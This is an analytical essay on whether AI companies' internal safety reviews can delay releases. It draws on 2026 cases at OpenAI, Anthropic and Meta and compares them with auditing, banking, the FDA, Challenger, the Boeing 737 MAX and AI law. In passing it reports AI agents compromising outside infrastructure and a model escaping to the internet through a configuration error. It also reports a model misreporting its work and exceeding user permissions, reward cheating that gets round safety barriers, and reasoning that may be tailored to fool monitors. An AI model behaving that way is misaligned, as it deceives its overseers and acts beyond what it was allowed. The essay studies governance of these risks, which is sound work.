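Leaks and lawsuits exposed many of the failed reviews, whereas companies tend to announce their own delays. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said they had held back a model for safety reasons. Such a delay is good evidence that internal review has power if the company would otherwise have released the model, but weaker evidence if an accident, a regulator or a commercial interest would have led to the same decision.

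### GPT-6 Astra and the summer pauses

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a published rule applying to a particular model. The rule was the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

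OpenAI described its decisions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The July events in the table come from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, and the launch date comes from Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

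| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored it with restrictions |
| After 20 July | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements |
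| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began a phased release that started with businesses, with the most advanced cybersecurity features limited to a small group of testers |

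The attack on Hugging Face is the simplest explanation for the two-week pause. OpenAI linked the pause to that incident and used the time to isolate its training environments and extend its monitoring. The pause also came before OpenAI had announced any finding about Astra, according to The Next Web's chronology. But OpenAI also told reporters, according to Fortune (2026), that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it cited the evidence about Astra as well. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety concerns. If so, in more than two and a half years under the framework, no internal review had led to a pause before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

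The restrictions of 7 August, which limited what OpenAI's researchers could do, fit the written rule better. OpenAI announced them the day after a test result led it to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework and adds that OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily.

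But OpenAI did not stop developing Astra altogether. Training and evaluations that already met the new requirements continued, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the more secure systems. The framework had no Critical safeguard standard yet, so OpenAI was writing its requirements while deciding whether Astra's development met them. The rule could make OpenAI slow down, but OpenAI itself judged when it had done enough. OpenAI did not disclose in its three posts what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

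OpenAI says the stricter security caused great cost and delays to its frontier research. The Next Web concluded from a chart OpenAI published that the company's computing power "moved rather than stopped" during the restrictions. A pause in one kind of training may therefore slow a company's overall progress less than the word "pause" suggests.

By 1 September OpenAI had much stronger evidence of what Astra could do. In one expert-led test, the model built an attack that ran commands on the computer itself after a browser opened a file. OpenAI also reported better safeguards. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 requests still got past the model's refusals, so the release also depended on classifiers, monitoring and limits on access.

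Limiting early access to a few defenders suited OpenAI's business as well as the safety argument. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was courting customers who wanted to use its models to prevent cyberattacks, and that it saw these sales as a critical source of revenue. But a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to hold back a large training run for weeks.

Staff may have had some influence outside the formal process. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that without a pause, even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. Sandhini Agarwal, who was leading the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, was among those who had recently left. A reviewer with no veto can still threaten to resign, and executives may take that seriously when experienced people are scarce. But this safeguard is unreliable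 because each resignation leaves fewer critics inside the company.

### The release OpenAI gave up

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. It was more deceptive, because it did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also did worse on "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for staying within the actions a user has permitted. The model continued tasks without asking, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

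The model had improved in other ways, including at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to the Greek news site Reporter, which relayed the Journal's account. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from becoming lazy when it meets an obstacle. Persistence makes a model more useful to customers, but it may also lead the model to bypass a restriction.

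OpenAI kept the base model on which it had carried out this reinforcement learning, and hoped to train it again to produce later GPT-6 models. It therefore gave up one release but kept much of the investment. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, but does not report whether that model came from the same base.

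Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. To show that a successor was safer, OpenAI would need held-back tests like Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. It did so the day before its annual developer conference, where it had previously presented new models. No published threshold is known to have required the decision, and the capabilities covered by the Preparedness Framework do not include dishonesty towards users. The case is the best public sign that OpenAI has kept the promise it made after the sycophancy episode to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch.

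OpenAI had other reasons for caution that week. On 20 September a different model had exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited access to the internet. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. An agent that exceeded its permissions would have been hard to defend so soon afterwards. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to halt ChatGPT's development.

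OpenAI's commercial position allowed it to wait. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers might also have abandoned an agent that misreported its own work. These commercial considerations probably made the decision easier, but the test results, unlike these considerations, explain why OpenAI shelved this model while it prepared to release others.

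It is less clear whether the testers had to overcome any opposition. Jain announced the decision, but OpenAI has not disclosed who made it or whether any executive wanted to launch. If the leaders agreed with the testers from the start, the case shows that alignment tests influence them, but not what would happen if they disagreed.

Altman played down the decision, telling CNBC that it was part of the normal course of business. 杨's *Altman：GPT-6.1 Astra安全不达标，没有IPO时间线，OpenAI不受Muse的威胁* reports his explanation that OpenAI often builds a model, finds in testing that it falls short of its standards, and improves it before release. If so, OpenAI has held back many models that the public never heard about, and its reviews affect releases more often than the record suggests. But Altman was also describing ordinary product development, since software companies fix faulty products before selling them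 without needing independent reviewers to tell them to. His remark does not show how often OpenAI held back a model only because it was unsafe, when it was otherwise good enough to sell.

The September training pause also raises the question of who may decide to resume. Thezvi notes that the safety-case guidelines OpenAI published that month list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the people who approve a training run. Two of those three are responsible for the research. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval does not rest with a single level of management.

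### Voluntary limits at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's leaders chose to withhold Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, and the company acknowledged that its policy did not require this. The model had exposed thousands of flaws in common software, none of which had a fix, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). Anthropic shared a version with selected companies so they could strengthen their defences. Axios reported that Anthropic expected other developers to release models with similar abilities within six to 18 months, so the restriction could only give defenders some time before such abilities became more widely available.

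In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product management, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The general public had waited about two months for a version of the model, and Anthropic used some of that time to add protections.

No regulator is known to have ordered the April decision, and it came before the summer's disclosures about models breaking into other organisations' systems. Commercial motives are harder to rule out, because announcing that a model is too powerful to release attracts attention, and companies that receive early access may become valuable customers. But Amodei counts the delay among the choices that put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* also relays a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted him to tone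 down his warnings about AI. The case reveals little about the power of the company's reviewers, since nobody has reported that a reviewer had to persuade an unwilling executive to restrict the release.

Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It argued that those safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. This position is coherent, because better protections may control a risk without a pause. But it depends on the safeguards working as described, and the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, disclosed the same month, is a reason to doubt that they do.

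Fortune (2026) reported that by 9 September both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Anthropic has had no general commitment to pause since version 3 of its policy, so the incidents explain its decision better than any written rule does. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic also says it delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a very large amount of data. A delay at that stage might show that a review was binding unusually early, but the reports of Anthropic's statement don't include the model's name or the length of the delay.

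Meta's example is the least detailed. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. An example of a company restraining itself helped that argument, which is a reason to want more detail than he gave. It is not clear which test the model failed, who objected, or whether Meta's framework required the delay. Meta had also reported that one of its models showed behaviour similar to a sandbox escape during internal testing, so an incident may have contributed to this delay too.

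### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions, who said that both companies had models far more capable than those on sale and that researchers had not found reliable ways to control them. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

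The employees described two technical problems that affect the evidence reviewers rely on. The first is that more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards during reinforcement learning, even by getting round safety barriers. The second is that the most advanced models now reveal less of their written reasoning or give false explanations, and researchers have supervised models partly by reading that reasoning. If Heron has learned what its monitors want to read, its reviewers could find nothing wrong in a thousand pages of its reasoning, and their clearance would still be worth much less than the same clearance for an older model.

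Several employees also told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and said they feared profit would come before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out that the report names none of them and includes no response from executives to that charge.

Both companies replied to the wider report. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic's first point is correct, and it is an objection to the internal use that some employees were discussing. Neither company disputed in its reply that staff have these doubts, and neither has announced that it will stop releasing models.

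OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week before the story appeared. Exame notes that the employees were worried about other, unreleased systems, so these releases do not show that OpenAI ignored their warnings. The story is better evidence of opinion inside the companies than of how their reviews work. An employee who tells a journalist that a model is unsafe may never have reviewed it, and Axios's sources did not describe an executive overriding a formal objection.

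Still, the doubts are widespread. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create tools for controlling the speed of development. According to Infobae, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to pause if necessary. By asking for this, laboratory leaders implicitly concede that their internal reviews may not be enough when competitors keep going.

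### The missing denominator

These cases include only models that companies held back. The public accounts of these decisions omit how many models the companies reviewed and how often their reviewers objected, so readers cannot judge from them how often internal review changes a decision.

Suppose two companies each hold back three models in a year after their reviewers object. Reviewers at the first company objected to four models, so its leaders accepted their advice 75% of the time. Reviewers at the second objected to 30, so its leaders accepted it only 10% of the time. Outsiders would see three announcements from each company and might conclude that both took safety equally seriously.

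Outsiders also need to know how many models were reviewed. If the first company's reviewers objected to four models out of five, they may be very strict, or the models may be very bad. Four objections in 400 reviews could mean that the engineers are careful or that the reviewers approve almost everything. The rate of objections alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but without it outsiders wouldn't know which ones to consider.

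The share of reviews that delay or stop a model depends on what counts as a review. If OpenAI counted the safety case for each research job, it could report thousands of reviews a year and a very low rate of objections. Counting only public releases would leave out a model like the one Anthropic's staff used heavily with no plan to sell it. Useful figures would therefore cover each gate separately and distinguish a model that waited two days for a repeated test from one that was never released.

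The count would also leave out objections that engineers settle early, because these require no delay and no executive decision. A company with good early reviews might therefore have fewer dramatic delays than a careless one. Altman's remark about the normal course of business may refer partly to settling objections early, which would be to OpenAI's credit.

Companies choose which delays to publicise, and in 2026 they had strong reasons to publicise some. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and facing demands for regulation, and announcing that it had held back a model could reassure investors and officials. Anthropic has since gone public, so its executives can see each day in the share price what investors think of their choices. Companies have little reason to announce that they launched a model against a reviewer's advice, because that would not reassure investors or officials.

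The most informative case would be one in which reviewers' objections delayed or stopped a launch that an executive wanted. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been such a case, but OpenAI has not published the testers' recommendation or the leadership's reply.

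## What does evidence from other industries show?

No controlled study of approval gates at AI companies appears to exist, and the companies disclose too little about their reviewers' objections for outsiders to run one. The best measurements come from other industries. Economists have run a randomised trial of whether auditors report more honestly when the company they audit doesn't pay them, and have compared banks whose risk managers had more or less standing. Researchers have also counted how often the American drug regulator follows its advisers. Nobody has comparable figures for warnings overridden under schedule pressure, but official inquiries into the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX describe how the checks on each failed.

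### Who pays the reviewer

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use, even though the rules bar a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allow the regulator to strike off auditors who file false reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

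Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories around two cities for the new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers'.

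The engineers also made unannounced visits to some factories still under the old system and found that the auditors' reports were badly wrong. The auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

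The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the factory was not paying them, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' own readings.

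The factories also became cleaner, though by less than the improvement in reporting might suggest. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by about half as much if the most extreme readings are capped. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed factories' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

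Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the trial can't show that changing who pays would have been enough. They doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but they did not randomise it separately. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

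The result applies most directly to outside evaluators hired by an AI company, because those who hope for another contract are in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat. A company can't assign its own staff at random or pay them from a central fund, but its board could set the lead reviewer's pay. Repeat measurement would be easier to copy. Someone outside Heron's safety team could rerun a random sample of its evaluations and report any differences to the board. The trial found tentative evidence that a recent check alone made auditors more accurate, even at factories still under the old system.

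Repeat checks would work better for test scores than for the final judgement of risk. A second engineer can remeasure the pollution from a chimney a few days later, but no instrument can measure whether Heron would help an expert build a weapon. Competent reviewers could honestly disagree about that, so a bonus for matching the second reviewer would reward agreement rather than accuracy. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could have a factory's electricity cut off, whereas an AI company's reviewers mostly report to the company.

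### The standing of a bank's risk managers

Bank risk managers are a closer comparison for internal reviewers, because they work for the company whose risks they assess. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. They collected information by hand on how each company organised its risk management and combined it into an index of the function's strength and independence.

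Companies that scored highly in 2006, just before the financial crisis, had less exposure to mortgage-backed securities from private issuers and a lower risk of large losses in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with higher scores took less risk overall from 2000 to 2008, after allowing for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives.

The *Journal of Finance* version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995 to 2010 and reports that higher-scoring companies also earned a higher return on assets. This is some evidence against the view that strong reviewers merely cost a company money. But the period includes a severe crisis, in which caution was unusually profitable, and an AI company in a boom might not see the same benefit.

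The risk managers also may not have caused any of this. Banks chose their own risk managers, and a cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid mortgage securities, even if the officer had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of a constant company culture. They also allow for the possibility that a company's past risks influence its later controls. Neither method fully rules out a common cause that changes over time, such as a new chief executive who strengthens risk management and sells risky assets in the same year.

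Later studies support the association but leave the same doubt about its cause. *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, by Baugh, Ege and Yust, examined banks from 2005 to 2017 and found that those that disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls later took more risk and performed worse. They were more likely to suffer large losses and less likely to make large gains. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found that those whose boards had adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed better.

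These findings do not show what would happen if a regulator forced a reluctant company to appoint a risk officer. After the financial crisis, American law required large banks to have a risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and a risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a 2019 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, suggests that such a rule might have no real effect, because banks could comply while treating it as "nothing more than a nuisance". An AI company could do the same. The Future of Life Institute wants Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, but the appointment would probably achieve little if the officer had no influence over releases.

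A safety reviewer at an AI company is in much the same position as a risk manager at a bank. Both warn executives, usually in private, about risks that may be profitable to take. But a bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when its loans go bad, so its executives have a selfish reason to listen. If Heron helped someone carry out an attack, most of the harm could fall on people with no connection to the company. Banks also learn from loan losses and market prices whether their risk managers were right, whereas an AI company may wait years for a comparable test of its reviewers, or never get one.

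### How often a regulator follows advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether to approve a drug. The committee usually votes, and the FDA is free to ignore the result. Unlike AI companies, the FDA leaves a public record, so researchers can calculate how often it follows the advice.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 409 committee meetings held between 2010 and 2021. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 88% of the 298 votes that could be compared with its actions. The table separates favourable and unfavourable votes on approvals.

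| Committee's vote | FDA followed it, one year later | FDA followed it, by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For a new drug | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against a new drug | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| For a new use of an existing drug | 31 of 36 (86%) | 33 of 36 (92%) |
| Against a new use of an existing drug | 18 of 21 (86%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |

The November 2022 figures for new drugs leave out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.

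Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, since the committees favoured most drugs and the FDA approved most. If the FDA had approved the same number of new drugs without regard to the votes, its decisions would still have matched about 62% of the votes. They actually matched 88%, so the votes and the decisions were clearly related.

Whether the FDA seems stricter or more lenient than its advisers depends on how long researchers track its decisions. After one year, it had not yet approved 22 new drugs that the committees supported, and had approved only eight that they opposed. By November 2022, only five of the drugs they supported remained unapproved, and the FDA had approved 20 that they opposed. An earlier analysis that Daval and colleagues cite, covering votes from 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time and was usually the stricter side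 when it did. This may be because the analysis followed the votes for only one year.

When the FDA approves a drug after a negative vote, it may be responding to new evidence rather than overriding its advisers. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait after a negative vote was 700 days, which left time for new evidence to appear, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. In six cases a committee that had opposed a drug supported it at a second meeting. But the FDA approved most drugs that had received a negative vote and were eventually approved without asking the committee again. Sometimes it plainly rejected the advice. Advisers wanted to delay two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until further trial results were available, but the FDA approved both before then. It also approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted almost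 unanimously against it.

A high rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisers does not prove that the advice had much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the FDA, or may simply predict what it was going to do anyway. The FDA might also organise a meeting in a way that favours the answer it wants, and it has some room to do so because the wording of the questions varies a great deal. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also explains that some voting members are temporary and join only for particular meetings.

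The FDA also asks for advice less often than it used to. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a more recent review of the research, interprets this as a strategy in which the FDA uses the committees to gain public legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit more ordinary ones, such as the time and expense of preparing for a meeting.

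Decision-makers can follow non-binding advice most of the time, which is encouraging for AI companies. A year after advisory committees voted against new drugs, the FDA was still following 88% of those votes, well above the half that leaders follow in the earlier numerical example. But that figure is a poor guide to what happens at OpenAI or Microsoft. Drug committees consist largely of outside experts who advise a regulator, usually in public, and the regulator does not sell the drug. AI reviewers privately advise their own employer about a product it wants to sell. An FDA official who rejects a vote can expect newspapers and doctors to ask why, while an AI executive may have to explain an override only to colleagues.

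The FDA's freedom not to consult its advisers does have a parallel at OpenAI, whose policy says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. An executive who expects an objection has a reason not to invite one. The problem of later versions also applies to AI. If reviewers oppose Heron in March and engineers retrain it in April, the head of research may sincerely believe that she has dealt with the objection. The reviewers can judge that better than she can, but the FDA's record suggests that decision-makers often don't go back to their advisers unless a rule requires it.

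AI companies could also publish a table like the one above without revealing anything about how a model works or how to misuse it.

### Challenger and the night before launch

NASA's space shuttle program had a review process with several stages, much like those AI companies are now building. Contractors certified their hardware in writing, and three successive levels of NASA management then reviewed it. The process did not prevent the launch of Challenger on 28 January 1986, when a seal in one of the booster rockets failed and the crew died.

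The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses participants' testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew the temperature at launch was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C). They worried that the boosters' rubber seals would be too stiff to close a joint in time. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

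At that moment Thiokol effectively had a veto. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, also challenged the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about 30. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launching. A senior executive, Jerry Mason, asked the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol returned to the call to recommend a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

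The engineers' evidence was incomplete. They could not say how likely the seals were to fail, and hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Normally that uncertainty would have counted against launching, because a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. But Boisjoly and Lund both said that the engineers had to show that night that it would fail. Lund testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

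Four senior officials with the final say on the launch, including the launch director, told the Rogers Commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Stanley Reinartz, who managed NASA's shuttle projects office in Alabama, had decided not to report the dispute to the next level, and Mulloy thought his own level had resolved it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. They were also unaware of an earlier formal restriction on launches, which NASA had imposed because of damage to the seals and Mulloy had waived six times in a row.

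The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to please a major customer. But Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him. There was also pressure well beyond that one call. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's finding that "unrelenting pressure" for more flights had grown while NASA was cutting its safety programmes. The problem with the joint was also years old, and the Rogers Commission found that NASA had played it down in management briefings as it got worse.

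A single disaster can't show how often engineers are right when they object. To measure the value of such warnings, we would also need to count the flights that NASA launched safely despite an objection. The commission knew how the flight had ended, whereas Mulloy could point to 24 successful launches under the existing rules. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre where Mulloy worked, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident, which means that much of what people believe about that night comes from one inquiry.

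Still, the case shows that the people who understand the danger may not hold the veto. NASA would have accepted a refusal from Thiokol, but Thiokol's managers could overrule their engineers. The same could happen if Heron's lead reviewer sent her objection through the head of research, who reported that the matter was settled. The final decision-maker needs to see the original objection as well as management's summary of it. A safety case, if the company enforces it, also guards against what happened to Lund, because missing evidence counts against the developers.

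AI reviewers might find it even harder to persuade anyone than Thiokol's engineers did. Those engineers could name the part, the temperature and the way it might fail, and they still lost the argument. The testers who thought OpenAI's sycophantic model "felt" slightly off had nothing so specific. But a company can withdraw a model from its servers within days, while nobody could call back Challenger once its boosters had ignited. An AI executive can therefore reasonably accept more uncertainty than a launch director about faults that do limited harm at first. That reasoning does not apply to a model that might help with a devastating attack in its first week, or to one whose weights a thief could copy.

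### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX was the twelfth version of an aircraft that had been flying for decades. In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it by amending an existing certificate, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

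Boeing employees did part of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's staff to check designs on its behalf, though the manufacturer still pays them. The House Transportation Committee identified an inherent conflict of interest in this role. It also criticised production pressure at Boeing, faulty assumptions about the MCAS flight-control software, and the company's concealment of crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

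The FAA did not make up for these weaknesses. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" along with Boeing's engineering and management. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. So giving a regulator the final decision does not guarantee that specialists will prevail.

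WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. The FAA defended its system, saying in a statement quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", though it also promised improvements. The crashes alone can't show how much delegation was to blame, because a government inspector who relied on the same mistaken assumptions about MCAS might also have approved it.

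Boeing's representatives acted for a public authority, an official role that AI companies' internal reviewers lack. If that role did not protect the representatives from conflicts of interest, a job title inside an AI company is unlikely to protect a reviewer. Missing information is an equally serious problem. A reviewer who is completely free to object can still approve a dangerous model if the developers withhold what she needs to know, so the seven checks cover access to evidence separately from reporting lines.

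Google DeepMind fully reassesses only some later versions of a model. This saves a lot of work, as amending an old aircraft certificate does, but both practices depend on someone recognising which small changes matter. Aircraft inspectors have long experience of how planes fail and detailed design standards to check them against. Heron's reviewers would have far less to help them decide whether a new version was still, for safety purposes, the same model.

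## Can law and outside assessors check the internal review?

An AI company's safety reviewers mostly report to the company, so their objections have consequences only if an executive or a director acts on them. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors' readings went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. The European Union and three American states now have laws that bear on AI companies' internal review, and outside assessors began working inside OpenAI in July 2026 and then inside Anthropic.

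### The European code

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

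Commitment 8 in that chapter requires each signatory to assign four responsibilities for large-scale risks: overseeing how the company manages them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. This division closely resembles the Three Lines Model.

The Code also presumes that one arrangement is good enough. In it, a board committee or another independent body handles oversight. The executive in charge of support and monitoring does not also run work that creates the risk, such as research or product development. A chief audit executive or someone similar provides assurance, backed by an internal audit function or its equivalent. If Heron's developer adopted this arrangement, its head of research could not be the executive who monitors Heron's risks. OpenAI moved safety back into research in July, so it matters which executive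 there is in charge of support and monitoring.

A signatory can also divide the jobs differently to suit its structure, and the Code provides for auditors to take part only where a company has them. Commitment 8 therefore encourages independence but does not guarantee it.

The same commitment lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk: staff can challenge decisions; their incentives and independence encourage unbiased assessment; the company reminds them of its whistleblowing policy every year; and it does not retaliate against anyone who reports information about these risks to the authorities. The mention of incentives is unusual, because none of the six companies has published how it pays its reviewers.

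The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The evaluators do not review the decision to launch the model. Signatories send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

### What American states require companies to describe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it at least once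 a year, and publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In its framework, a company has to explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively itself, how it uses outside assessors, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the process. The law does not prescribe what these arrangements must be. Heron's developer could truthfully write that its head of research chooses the reviewers, sets their bonuses and makes the final decision on every launch. That description would be clear, but it would not make the reviewers any more independent.

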